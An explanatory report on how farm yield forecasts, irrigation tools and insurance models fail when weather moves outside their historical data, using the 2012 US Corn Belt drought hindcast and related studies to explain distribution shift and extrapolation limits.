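# How automated farm decision systems fail when the climate moves beyond past weather

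## What these systems decide and how a changing climate affects them

An agronomic decision system is software that turns weather, soil and crop data into a farm decision. It may produce a forecast, make a recommendation or control a machine directly. Farmers use such systems to choose planting dates and fertiliser rates. Insurers use them to decide when a drought policy pays, and governments use them to estimate a harvest before it comes in. Some use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Many are older and use simpler rules, such as a rainfall threshold or a running total of warm days.

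All these systems depend on records of past weather and harvests. When people use a model in conditions that differ from those it was fitted to, researchers call the difference distribution shift. A warming climate is one cause, and farmers also cause it when they change varieties or practices. Dixon (2026) reported in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* that November 2026 was the warmest November on record, about 2.05 °C above the 1850–1900 average. A global average is a poor guide to conditions in any one field, but as it rises, more fields have weather that is missing from their own records. Well-documented cases of trouble include the US drought of 2012, the French wheat harvest of 2016 and a drought insurance policy in Malawi in the same year.

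### One season on one farm

On an irrigated maize farm in Nebraska, for example, the first decision of the year comes in late winter, when the farmer buys crop insurance. A common type of US policy guarantees a share of the farm's own average yield, which the insurer calculates from four to ten years of records. In 2023, 66% of US farms with row crops bought federal crop insurance, according to the US Department of Agriculture's survey report *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024).

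In April the farmer chooses a planting date. Maize germinates poorly in soil colder than about 10 °C, so planting tools combine soil temperature with the weather forecast and weigh the risk of a late frost against the drawbacks of a shorter season. To set the seed rate, software divides the field into zones using soil maps and yield maps from earlier years, then assigns each zone a number of seeds per hectare. The planter changes its rate as it crosses from one zone to the next.

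The right amount of nitrogen fertiliser is harder to determine, because it depends on rain that has not fallen yet. Heavy rain washes nitrate below the roots, and in a dry summer the crop cannot use all the nitrogen it has. A typical nitrogen tool estimates how much the crop will need and how much the soil will supply, and recommends applying the difference.

From June the farm irrigates. Scheduling software keeps a daily account of the water in the soil:

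soil water tomorrow = soil water today + rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage

Evapotranspiration is the water that soil and leaves lose to the air. When the soil's water balance drops below a set level, the software recommends irrigation. Most farmers still go by how the plants look. In USDA's 2023 irrigation survey, 10,961 of 13,128 Nebraska farms said they used the condition of the crop to decide when to irrigate. Farms could name more than one method, and 3,335 used soil-moisture sensors, while 228 ran a computer simulation.

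Weeds need attention in the same weeks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes sprayers that use machine learning to treat specific spots, and mechanical weeders that use it to start and stop their blades to avoid cutting the crop. By late summer, forecasts of the national yield move grain prices, and the farmer has to decide how much of the crop to sell before harvest. At harvest, the combine's yield monitor maps how much each part of the field produced. That map is used for next year's seed and nitrogen recommendations, and the harvest also updates the farm's average yield, which is used to calculate its next insurance guarantee.

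### Forecasts, recommendations and machine actions

The three kinds of output differ in who can catch a mistake. A forecast gives a likely outcome, and the person who reads it decides what to do. A recommendation names the action, but the farmer can still reject, change or stop it, and sometimes has little choice but to do so. In a survey of producers that RFD-TV covered in *Farmers Remain Cautious About AI as USDA Puts It to Work*, nearly two-thirds said labour, equipment or timing sometimes made data-driven recommendations hard to follow, and another 22% said this happened often. When a sprayer opens its own nozzles, the farmer usually finds an error only after the chemical is on the ground.

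Official surveys count technologies, not kinds of decisions, so the table below matches the two only roughly. The US figures come from USDA's farm-size and irrigation surveys and its *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). The European figure is from Eurostat, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026).

| Kind of output | What the survey counted | Share of farms | Source |
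|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or other information | US farms reading national crop statistics reports online, 2025 | 11% | USDA |
| Forecast or other information | Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps, US crop farms, 2023 | 13% of small farms, 68% of large-scale farms | USDA |
| Recommendation | Commercial or government irrigation scheduling, US irrigating farms, 2023 | 8% | USDA |
| Recommendation | Computer simulation models for irrigation, US irrigating farms, 2023 | 0.8% | USDA |
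| Machine action | Variable-rate seeding, fertiliser or pesticide, US crop farms, 2023 | 5% of small farms, 45% of large-scale farms | USDA |
| Machine action | Automatic steering, US crop farms, 2023 | 9% of small farms, 70% of large-scale farms | USDA |
| Machine action | Robotics, EU farms, 2023 | 7% | Cyprus Mail |

These US categories have no separate row for software that recommends a planting date or nitrogen rate. Variable-rate equipment also doesn't fit neatly into either of two rows, because the machine usually follows a map that a person or program made beforehand.

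The share of US farms using any precision agriculture practice fell from 27% in 2023 to 22% in 2025, and in Nebraska from 55% to 41%, according to the USDA. The USDA asks a single yes-or-no question covering satellite guidance, yield maps, drones, electronic tags and milking robots, so the answers don't show which of these technologies farmers stopped using. The decline may be partly due to a farm slump of several years that squeezed spending, which Hirtzer (2026) describes in *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says*.

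Counts of farms also understate how much farmland the software is used on. About 18% of EU farms used precision farming in 2023, but they managed about 44% of the farmland. *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025), a survey of 1,444 farmers in nine EU countries by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also found that general office software was common, while expensive crop and livestock technology was much less common and used mainly by larger farms.

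The figures for AI use come from private surveys and vary widely. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that 17% of the world's farmers use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in farm tasks, according to Hirtzer. Bushel, a company that sells software to the grain trade, found that 14% of US and Canadian farmers use AI tools, according to Feed & Grain's *Bushel's State of the Farm report highlights early AI use*. The marketing firm MorganMyers found 75%, according to AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026), but it counted everyone who had ever used a tool such as ChatGPT to support the farm, which partly explains the gap. None of these figures measures how many planting or fertiliser decisions depend on AI.

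### How the models are built

Behind most of these outputs is one of two kinds of model, or a mixture of both.

A statistical model starts from a table. Each row is one field or county in one year, with the weather, soil and management (x) and the harvest that followed (y). The modeller chooses a type of formula f with adjustable numbers θ, and a computer searches for the values of θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

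minimise Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

In a simple regression, f might be an upward trend for better varieties plus one coefficient for July rain and another for hot days. Machine-learning methods use a far more flexible f, sometimes with millions of adjustable numbers. The modeller then tests the fitted model on rows that were not used to fit it.

This procedure assumes that future rows will resemble past ones, but it does not require f to describe correctly how plants grow. OECD's *AI in agriculture* points out that current machine-learning methods are better at finding correlations than causes. For example, suppose every hot summer in the record was also dry. The fit cannot separate heat damage from drought damage, and it may attribute all the loss to heat. If it does, its forecast for a hot, wet summer will be wrong, even though it scored very well on past years. For weather outside the record,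 the forecast depends on the shape of the formula. A straight line continues at the same slope, however extreme the weather. A standard decision tree predicts an average of yields it was fitted to, so it cannot forecast a harvest worse than the worst in its data.

Short records make this worse. Many yield models train on less than ten years of data, according to *VITA* (2025), a paper that proposes a forecasting method meant to cope with extreme weather. If each year independently has a 5% chance of drought, a ten-year record has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing none.

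A process-based crop model simulates the plant instead. Day by day it adds up warmth to time the flowering, converts captured sunlight into plant matter, and draws water and nitrogen from the soil. In simplified form:

growth today = sunlight captured × conversion efficiency × stress factor

The stress factor ranges from 0 (no growth) to 1 (no stress). Sweet, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) count more than 40 process-based models for wheat alone in *Transdisciplinary coordination is essential for advancing agricultural modeling with machine learning*. Because the equations in these models describe processes, a modeller can run them for conditions with no harvest records, such as a warmer climate, a new variety or a different planting date. The models also calculate water use and nutrient losses, which a model fitted only to yields does not.

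Crop models also depend on past data through their parameters. Modellers take some parameters from experiments and adjust the rest, often by trial and error, until simulated yields match observed ones. Sweet and colleagues note that the parameters often outnumber the observations. When they do, several different settings can fit past yields about equally well but predict different yields in a new climate. Most of these models also ignore pests, diseases and weeds, and researchers have found that they underestimate the damage from heavy rain, extreme heat and drought.

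Crop models are particularly weak at handling combined stresses. Suppose heat alone would cut growth to 0.7 of its potential and drought alone to 0.6. A model that multiplies the two factors gives 0.42, while one that applies only the more severe factor gives 0.6. Sweet and colleagues report that hardly anyone has evaluated how stress factors perform when stresses combine.

Both kinds of model can fail in conditions outside their data. A statistical model can produce physically impossible results. A process-based model usually produces plausible results, but they may be just as wrong, and the errors are harder to spot. Some researchers now combine the two, for instance by using simulated crop growth as an extra input to a machine-learning model.

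### Two kinds of distribution shift

Probability notation makes it possible to say precisely what has changed. Write P(x) for how often each kind of weather occurs and P(y | x) for the range of yields that follows given weather. Together they describe everything in the modeller's table:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the Nebraska farm might grow the same maize in the same way but have twice as many days above 35 °C. The crop would respond to each hot day as it always did.

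Relationship shift, called concept shift in the literature, is a change in P(y | x), so that the same weather now gives a different yield. For example, if a farmer switches to a variety that ripens three weeks earlier, a dry August that used to ruin the harvest now arrives when the grain is nearly full, so it does less damage.

Whether a change is an input shift or a relationship shift depends on what the modeller measures. Carbon dioxide in the air raises the yields of many crops, so its accumulation causes a relationship shift in a model whose only inputs are temperature and rain. If the model also includes carbon dioxide as an input, the same change is an input shift.

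The remedies differ as well. Under pure input shift the old data still hold the right answers, in the wrong proportions. A modeller can correct the proportions by giving each past season the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that hot years count for more. This works only where the old record contains some seasons of the kind in question. If P_old(x) is zero, there is nothing to reweight. Under relationship shift, reweighting does not help at all, because the old rows give the wrong yield for the weather. The modeller needs harvests from after the change, or a model that represents the change explicitly.

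*FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the exchange of carbon and water between land and air, measures the two changes separately and treats them as different failure modes. In its tests of prediction forward in time, the change was mostly in P(y | x). The benchmark covers whole ecosystems, not farms, but this result is a reason to doubt that a changing climate only makes familiar hot days more common.

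### New values and new combinations

Extrapolation means predicting for values, or combinations of values, that are not in the data used to fit the model. A program can easily detect a July hotter than any in the record by comparing its temperature with the previous maximum.

Combinations are harder. Suppose that summer temperature and summer rain each follow a bell curve and that hot summers tend to be dry, with a correlation of −0.7. A summer 1.5 standard deviations hotter than average, or hotter still, comes about once in 15 years, and so does one that much wetter than average. Neither would trouble a check on single variables. The standard measure of how unusual a pair of values a and b is, both in standard deviations, is

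d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. For a hot, dry summer (1.5 and −1.5) d² is about 2.6, and a summer at least that unusual comes about one year in four. For a hot, wet summer (1.5 and 1.5) d² is 15, and the odds are about one in 1,800. A 40-year record will almost certainly lack such a summer, though both of its ingredients are familiar. French wheat in 2016 met a combination of this sort, and forecasters did not anticipate the failure until shortly before harvest.

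A current example of a new value comes from the Pacific Ocean. El Niño is a natural warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that happens every few years, when the trade winds weaken and warm surface water spreads east. It shifts rainfall around the tropics, which makes drought more likely in some farming regions, including southern Africa and eastern Australia, and floods more likely in others.

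The current El Niño is the strongest since modern records began in 1950, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026). Three weeks earlier, NOAA's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), the US government's monthly assessment, put the chance of a record at about 60% on its own index. A seasonal forecast that uses Pacific temperature to predict local rain is now extrapolating beyond past observations. NOAA adds that even a very strong El Niño does not guarantee the usual local effects, so a farm in southern Africa may still get its rain.

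### An early statement of the risks

In 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge and at CGIAR, a global consortium of agricultural research institutes, described what might go wrong as AI spread through farming. They drew mostly on the history of farm technology and on accidents in other industries, because few failures of farm AI were on record.

Their first concern was that decades of research on wheat, rice and maize had left too little data on crops such as cassava and sorghum, on mixed planting, and on the practices of Indigenous farmers. They warned that advice built on such data could be poor and that farmers would stop trusting it. Later work provides good evidence for the warning about poor advice. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) took yield models fitted to several African countries and tested each on a country left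 out of the fit. For Rwanda, the typical error exceeded 2,100 kg per hectare, over half the country's mean yield of 3,993 kg. The models did worst where yields differed most from those in the fitting data. These tests involved a change of place rather than climate, but the weakness is the same. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, adds that most yield models have never been properly tested outside their own regions and years.

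The Cambridge and CGIAR group also worried about models optimised for yield. Yield is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want, such as profit, a secure food supply or clean water. Earlier technologies designed to raise yield had contributed to pollution, new pest problems and loss of biodiversity. Sweet and colleagues have since observed that machine-learning studies of crops usually predict a single target, most often yield. But farmers have several aims. Among US farms with variable-rate equipment, 58% told USDA that they had adopted it to raise yields, 62% to spend less on inputs, and 36% to improve soils or reduce environmental impacts. Whether the software helps farmers cut input spending, improve soils or reduce environmental impacts depends on how its makers defined the target.

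The last set of risks came from deployment at scale. If the same algorithms fertilise and irrigate large areas of one crop, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could damage all of it together. Errors that strike many farms at once because they share a model, an input or a market are called correlated failures. The group also feared cyberattacks on the few machine-learning platforms that most developers use. Some form of precision farming is used on 44% of EU farmland, so the exposure is real, but the shared errors recorded so far have come through climate forecasts and satellite positioning, which farms relied on long before they used AI.

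### What is public about commercial products

A government that forecasts a harvest publishes the forecast and, some months later, the actual harvest, so anyone can calculate the error. A company that sells nitrogen or planting advice delivers it to a customer's account, and usually only the company and the farmer know what the farmer then did and what the field yielded.

Outsiders can seldom fill the gap. Sweet and colleagues write that the data behind machine-learning research on crops are usually closed because of the financial interests and privacy concerns of those involved. Farmers in the Joint Research Centre's survey were also selective about sharing data, mainly out of concern for privacy, security and control.

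Independent tests of commercial products exist. University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) examined whether ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, could support real crop production decisions. But a trial of one version of one model does not show how a product's advice turns out across drought, flood and ordinary years. Some vendors may keep records of this kind, and some may have published parts of them. Without multi-year records that outsiders can check, nobody can say whether commercial systems do better or worse than public ones when the weather moves outside the historical range.

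The documented cases lean towards public systems, such as government yield forecasts, university decision tools and insurance that states buy. Their forecasts and results are publicly available, so their errors are easier to find. A count of known failures is therefore a poor guide to which systems fail most.

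## The 2012 drought in the US Corn Belt: yield models beyond the range of their data

The Corn Belt is the part of the US Midwest that grows most of the country's maize, which Americans call corn. The drought of 2012 was the most intense and widespread there in the past hundred years, according to Jin (2019). It was a flash drought, one that sets in within weeks. It developed in May, intensified quickly and peaked in mid-July, around the time when corn is most sensitive to a lack of water. The national corn yield fell by about 13%, and the Corn Belt did worse. Across the 763 counties that *VITA* covers, the average was 107.6 bushels per acre, 27% below the five-year average. (One bushel of corn per acre is about 63 kg per hectare.)

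Weather models that forecast a few weeks ahead did poorly on the lack of rain in spring and early summer 2012, and only moderately well on temperature, according to earlier research summarised by Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026) in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*. Even a perfect weather forecast would not have guaranteed an accurate yield forecast, because yield models have to turn weather into bushels, and some of the weather in 2012 was more extreme than anything in their records. Gupta and colleagues tested how well nine kinds of yield model performed under such conditions.

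### The test on 2012

Their data cover 1,413 counties, with daily values of 16 weather variables from 10 April to 6 November. The variables include temperature, rain, wind, sunlight and vapour pressure deficit, which measures how dry the air is as the gap between the water vapour it holds and the most it could hold at that temperature. For most of the models, the researchers condensed the daily values into statistics for three-month windows and added each county's past yields. They trained the models on data from 1980 to 2011 and used them to predict every county's yield for 2012.

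This is a hindcast, a forecast made afterwards as if on a past date, using only the information available then. The date here is early November, when most of the corn crop has usually been harvested. The test therefore measures how well the models estimate yield from a season's weather, and it provides little evidence of what anyone could have predicted in June.

The researchers scored the models with two common measures. If yᵢ is the yield of county i, ŷᵢ the prediction, ȳ the average yield of all the counties that year and n the number of counties, then

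RMSE = √( Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n )

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of a model's errors, in bushels per acre. R² compares the model with a forecast that gives every county that year's average yield. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than that forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Model | R² in 2012 | RMSE (bushels per acre) | Reported bias |
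|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso trained on 2012 itself | 0.79 | 19.0 | −2.0 |
| VITA | 0.56 | 27.1 | 4.2 |
| Huber regression | 0.43 | 30.9 | −0.4 |
| Lasso | 0.41 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 36.1 | 17.1 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 37.9 | 19.3 |
| Extreme lasso | 0.05 | 40.0 | −1.8 |

Lasso is a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. Huber regression is also linear but gives large errors less influence on the fit, while extreme lasso gives them more. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. VITA is a neural network that trains first on weather alone and then on yields.

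For the first row, the researchers trained a lasso on 80% of the 2012 counties and used it to predict the other 20%. Its score of 0.79 shows that a linear formula can describe the drought year fairly well. The formula that fitted earlier years was wrong for 2012, perhaps because damage grows faster in extreme heat, and perhaps also because denser planting had made corn more sensitive to drought. But 0.79 is too high a target for forecasters, because neighbouring counties in the same drought have similar yields, and forecasters don't know the yields of 80% of counties when they have to predict the rest.

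### How R² can hide a bad year

The researchers repeated the test for 2013, a normal year. Lasso's RMSE was 23.9 bushels in 2013, compared with 31.4 in the 2012 drought. Its R² in 2013 was 0.40, almost the same as in 2012, so R² alone would not show that the model's errors were larger in the drought.

Both figures are correct. The two measures are linked by

RMSE = s · √(1 − R²)

where s is the standard deviation of yields across counties in that year. The published scores imply that s was about 41 bushels in 2012 and 31 in 2013. The drought ruined some counties and spared others, so giving every county the average became a much worse forecast. Lasso got worse too, by about the same proportion, and R² only registers the comparison between them. For an insurer or a grain buyer, the error in bushels matters more.

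Lasso and the random forest also made different kinds of error. Mean squared error is the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors around it. Lasso's bias in 2012 was 3 bushels, which accounts for about 1% of its mean squared error. Its predictions were nearly right about the overall level of the harvest but wrong about which counties would suffer most. The random forest's bias was 19 bushels, which accounts for about a quarter of its mean squared error.

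### Two points to check in the paper

The direction of that 19-bushel error is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues define bias as observed yield minus predicted yield, so a positive number should mean that the forecast was too low. By that definition, the random forest underestimated yields in one of the worst droughts in decades, although it had trained mostly on better years. Lasso's bias of −15.3 in 2013 is also odd, because it would mean that the model overestimated yields just after the drought had lowered the past yields it used as inputs. If the signs are reversed, the models overestimated yields in the drought and underestimated them in the recovery, as one would expect of models fitted mainly to ordinary years. The researchers therefore probably calculated predicted minus observed yield, but only their code could confirm this.

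An adapted version of VITA gives more weight to weather resembling the 2012 growing season. The researchers measured that resemblance using the actual vapour pressure deficit of weeks 15 to 35 of 2012, roughly mid-April to the end of August. A forecaster would have had those figures in September but not in June.

The adapted model's formula also lists an extra weight for the year 2012. This weight matters only if the training data include the 2012 harvest, which the model is supposed to predict in the 2012 test. According to the paper, all models for 2012 were trained on data up to 2011, so the weight probably belongs to the 2013 test, where the 2012 harvest is legitimate training data. Either way, the adaptation barely changed the 2012 result, raising R² from 0.559 to 0.560.

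### Why decision trees cannot extrapolate

An invented example shows why the tree models did so much worse than the linear ones. Suppose a model predicts yield from the average daily high in July. In the training data, yield is 180 bushels at 30 °C and falls by 5 bushels per degree, reaching 160 at 34 °C, the hottest July on record. Above 34 °C, yield actually falls by 8 bushels per degree, but the model has no data from that range.

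| Average July high | True yield | Straight line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| 34 °C | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 36 °C | 144 | 150 | 160 |
| 38 °C | 128 | 140 | 160 |

A decision tree sorts past seasons with yes-or-no questions, such as whether July was hotter than 33 °C, until it has small groups of similar seasons. Its prediction for a new season is the average yield of the group that the season falls into. A July at 38 °C gives the same answers as one at 34 °C, so it gets the same forecast of 160 bushels. Random forests, which average hundreds of trees, and boosted trees, which add them together, have the same problem, because each tree's forecast stays constant beyond the hottest season in the data. The straight line is also wrong, by 12 bushels, but its forecast keeps falling as July gets hotter.

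Real models have some protection that this example leaves out, because they train on many counties and a summer that breaks the record in Iowa may be ordinary further south. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure* that an unusually warm season in one place has usually occurred somewhere else before. This protection was not enough in the 2012 test, where the tree models could draw on data from hot counties and still had the largest biases.

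In 2009 the economists Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts compared decades of US county yields with the time crops had spent at each temperature. They found that corn yields rose with temperature up to about 29 °C and fell steeply above that.

A threshold like this makes losses accelerate as the average temperature of a season rises. Suppose daily highs in July are spread evenly over the ten degrees around the monthly average, and only the degrees above 30 °C do harm. The harmful heat is then 0.45 degrees per day at an average of 28 °C, 1.25 at 30 °C, 2.45 at 32 °C and 4.05 at 34 °C. Going from 28 to 30 °C adds 0.8 harmful degrees per day, while going from 32 to 34 °C adds 1.6. Each harmful degree does the same damage, so the yield falls twice as fast over the hotter range. A model fitted to mild summers has data only from the range where losses grow slowly.

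Schauberger (2017), in *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures*, found that high temperatures reduce yields both in US harvest records and in crop model simulations. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from heat itself. Irrigation reduces the loss, which suggests that lack of water causes part of it. Rigden, Mueller and colleagues explain in *Combined influence of soil moisture and atmospheric evaporative demand* that the effects of heat and lack of water are hard to separate, partly because good soil moisture data have been scarce.

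Vapour pressure deficit and reference evapotranspiration (the water that a standard grass surface would lose to the air) were the variables furthest from their usual values in 2012. Both combine the effects of heat and dryness. Rainfall, averaged over the season and all counties, was less unusual.

### Tests on other regions and years

One drought and one crop are weak evidence about yield models in general, but other researchers have found similar weaknesses elsewhere. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, Chakravarty (2026) tested two neural networks on corn and soybean yields in more than 1,200 US counties. GNN-RNN combines each county's weather with information from its neighbours, and MMST-ViT also uses satellite images. Chakravarty trained both on data from 2017 to 2021 and used them to predict yields in 2022, either in the training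 region or in one excluded from training.

When trained and tested in the Heartland, the centre of the Corn Belt, GNN-RNN had an RMSE of 22.7 bushels per acre for corn. The same Heartland model had an RMSE of 56.2 in the Prairie Gateway, a hot, semi-arid region of the southern plains, and MMST-ViT's was 89.9 on the same transfer. The Prairie Gateway is hard to predict even with local training data, as a GNN-RNN trained there had an RMSE of 42.9. In many unseen regions R² was negative, which means the average yield would have been a better forecast.

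Chakravarty suggests several reasons, including air drier than any in the training regions and sparse, noisy yield records. Irrigation is probably an important one. Many Prairie Gateway farmers water their crops, so a dry month affects yields differently there than in Illinois. Because the models' inputs do not include irrigation, this difference is a relationship shift.

These results also bear on the idea that a model can learn about hot years from data on hot places. A GNN-RNN trained on the Prairie Gateway had an error of 33.3 bushels in the Heartland, nearly 50% higher than that of the model trained locally. Training on three other regions together reduced the error to 27.8 bushels. Variety in the training data seems to help, but it did not fully replace local records. The comparison is indirect because the test year was 2022, which did not have a drought like that of 2012.

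*Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (Baatz, 2025) tested models of winter wheat yield in Germany in two ways. The easier test used a random 10% of districts and years. The harder one used two whole years excluded from training, 2004, when the national yield was high, and 2018, when it was low. Every model had a positive R² on the random sample. On the excluded years, many still had a positive R², but others had a negative one. Few beat a reference model whose only input was each district's average yield, which suggests that much of their apparent skill came from learning which districts usually have high yields.

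The neural networks that scored higher on the random sample tended to score lower on the unseen years. Choosing a network by its random-sample score could therefore easily have meant choosing one of the less accurate ones for the unseen years. Two years are too few to show a general pattern.

Testing a yield model on a random sample of the data makes it look more accurate than it is, because yields in neighbouring places rise and fall together. If the training data include most German districts in 2018, a model can learn that 2018 was a bad year without learning why. In *CY-Bench*, a public dataset for testing maize and wheat forecasts, Paudel, Kallenberg and colleagues therefore recommend holding out a whole year at a time, so that the model is tested on a year it was not trained on. Holding out a region instead tests whether the model works in a place with no yield records. Training only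 on earlier years, as in the 2012 test, is stricter than holding out one year because it also excludes later harvests, which a forecaster would not have.

The way modellers split the data also affects which weather variables they choose. Sweet, Müller and colleagues studied this with simulated yields, because a crop model's equations show which variables affect yield. Humidity, for instance, did not directly affect the simulated yields, although low-yield years tended to have dry air. When the researchers chose variables by how well they predicted yields in unseen years, most were real inputs to the crop model. Random splits gave the lowest share of real inputs. The effect on forecast accuracy was fairly small, so a model can rely on the wrong variables and still appear accurate.

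Common tools for explaining models do not reliably reveal when a model fails on unseen years. Baatz calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, and found that the explanations were plausible even for models that failed on those years.

### Reweighting and pretraining

If ordinary years dominate the record, one remedy is to give the bad years more weight. Gupta and colleagues tried this with TrAdaBoost.R2, which fits a series of models and reweights the training examples after each one. It splits the examples into a target group that resembles the year to be forecast and a larger source group. At each step it multiplies the weight of each source example by β^e, where e is the error scaled from 0 to 1 and β is a number between 0 and 1, so source examples that fit badly lose weight. Target examples that are predicted badly gain weight.

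For the target group, the researchers chose the five years before 2012 and four earlier years with extreme weather. They also cut the weather variables from 16 to two, vapour pressure deficit and reference evapotranspiration. R² rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and nearly all the gain came from discarding variables. In separate tests, the two variables without the extra years gave 0.48, while the extra years with all 16 variables gave 0.37, below the original 0.40.

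The choice of years may be part of the reason. The paper describes all four as years of heat and drought, but one of them is 1993, when the problem was heavy rain. The air in 2012 was also drier than in the earlier years, so even the best-chosen examples were milder than the season the models had to forecast. Extreme lasso, which is built to fit the largest deviations, had the lowest score.

*Retrieval-Augmented Multi-scale Framework for County-Level Crop Yield Prediction Across Large Regions* (Sun, Yu and Cheng, 2026) describes a newer method that retrieves similar past cases for each forecast and adjusts them for differences between years that the inputs do not explain. In tests on corn yields from 630 US counties, the model beat the alternatives it was compared with. It has the same limit, however, because it works only if the past data include similar seasons.

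Pretraining has a better record. Weather data are plentiful, but there is only one yield figure per county per year. The VITA model therefore trains first on weather from across the Americas, learning to fill in up to 25 of 31 weather variables from the rest. It then trains on yields, starting from what it has learned about how the weather variables relate to each other.

The VITA paper reports an average R² of 0.73 for corn over five extreme years, but this average is a poor guide to the model's performance in droughts. Three of those years (2004, 2009 and 2014) were extreme because harvests were unusually good, and in 2002 the yield was only 6% below average. For 2012, the only year with a severe harvest failure, R² was 0.48. Gupta and colleagues got 0.56 from VITA with a longer training period and different weather data. That was the best result in their test, but the RMSE was still 27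 bushels per acre.

Across 27 combinations of training settings, pretraining raised VITA's average R² over the five extreme years from about 0.47 to about 0.70. Results without pretraining varied widely, but the best single run still reached 0.67, against 0.73 with pretraining, so the main benefit was fewer bad runs. The pretraining weather data covers 1984 to 2022, so it includes years that a forecaster in 2012 could not have had. A version pretrained only on weather from Central and South America averaged 0.63, which suggests that most of the benefit does not depend on pretraining on US weather.

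VITA also did well when its developers cut off the weather data at the end of July. Its average R² for corn fell only from 0.73 to 0.69. They compare this with 0.23 for a linear regression modelled on one used by US government economists. The regression's score does not measure the accuracy of the official US crop forecast, which, as Paudel and colleagues note, relies mainly on field surveys.

### Combining machine learning with crop models

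A process-based crop model's predictions keep changing as the weather moves beyond the historical record, and researchers combine these models with machine learning to try to make use of that property. According to a 2025 overview by Sweet and colleagues, they use simulated growth as an input to the learned model, train it on simulated harvests, replace a weak part of the crop model with a learned one, or constrain the learned model to follow known rules of plant growth.

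Beyond the record, a hybrid of this kind is only as accurate as its crop model, as the invented example shows. Suppose the crop model is accurate up to 34 °C and then predicts that yield falls by 7 bushels per degree. It has no errors within the record for a tree model to learn to correct, so the tree adds nothing at 38 °C either, and the hybrid predicts 160 − 28 = 132 bushels. The true yield is 128, and the tree alone predicted 160. If the crop model instead underestimates heat damage, as many do, and predicts a loss of only 3 bushels per degree, the hybrid predicts 148, which is worse than the straight line's 140.

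Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-guided machine learning for county-level corn yield prediction under drought*, developed a hybrid model to address the problem that the 2012 test poses. Results for hybrids are mixed. Built-in knowledge can help a model in unfamiliar years and regions, but badly chosen constraints can make its predictions worse, as Sweet, Müller and colleagues point out.

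### Predicting failure instead of yield

Sweet, Müller and colleagues made the task easier by predicting only whether a harvest would fail. They counted a yield as a failure if it was lower than 90% of the yields in the same place during the training period. A model can classify a harvest correctly without accurately predicting how far yield will fall. In the invented example, a forecast of 140 at 38 °C and the true yield of 128 might both count as failures.

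The researchers summarise daily weather over random stretches of the growing season, for example as average rainfall or the number of hot days. A tree-based model selects the summaries that best predict failures in unseen years. After 100 rounds, the researchers group similar selections and keep the ten that recur most. They then use those ten numbers in a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives the probability of failure.

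This model was trained on simulated US maize yields from the first decades of the twentieth century and tested on more than 70 later years. The predicted and simulated yearly shares of places with a failed harvest had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.91. Accuracy did not decline over the decades, and the model also worked in southern areas that had supplied no training data.

This is strong evidence that a simple model can keep working through a long shift in its inputs, but weaker evidence about real farms, because the yields came from crop models that hold varieties and farming methods fixed. The training period also included the hot, dry 1930s, so the simple model had already been trained on severe droughts.

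The researchers then applied the method to real yields from 551 mostly unirrigated counties, using 1983 to 2007 for training and 2008 to 2017 for testing. Four weather measures were enough to identify most of the counties that failed in 2012. The correlation between the predicted and actual share of failed counties was 0.98 over the ten test years, but with so few years, one exceptional drought can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The model could not account for the losses from heavy rain in 1993, even though that year was in its training data. The researchers think it may have needed soil moisture as an input.

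### Flagging unfamiliar weather

Software can also warn users when the weather is outside the range of its training data, but comparing each variable with its past minimum and maximum raises too many alarms. With 32 years of data and a stable climate, a new year has a 2 in 33 chance, about 6%, of setting a record high or low for any one variable. With 16 independent variables, the chance of at least one record is 1 − (31/33)¹⁶, or about 63%. Real weather variables are correlated, which lowers the figure, but users would still soon learn to ignore the warnings. Checking each variable separately also misses new combinations of weather conditions, as in France in 2016.

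A more useful flag would measure how far outside the range a season is and focus on the variables that matter most for yield. In 2012 it would have had to track vapour pressure deficit, while a flag based on total rainfall might not have been triggered. Gupta and colleagues measured these deviations after the event and did not test them as a warning system. The result also depends on which record a season is compared with. A dry summer in Iowa may be far outside Iowa's own history but within the range of all counties combined, and Chakravarty's results suggest that having data from distant counties is only limited reassurance.

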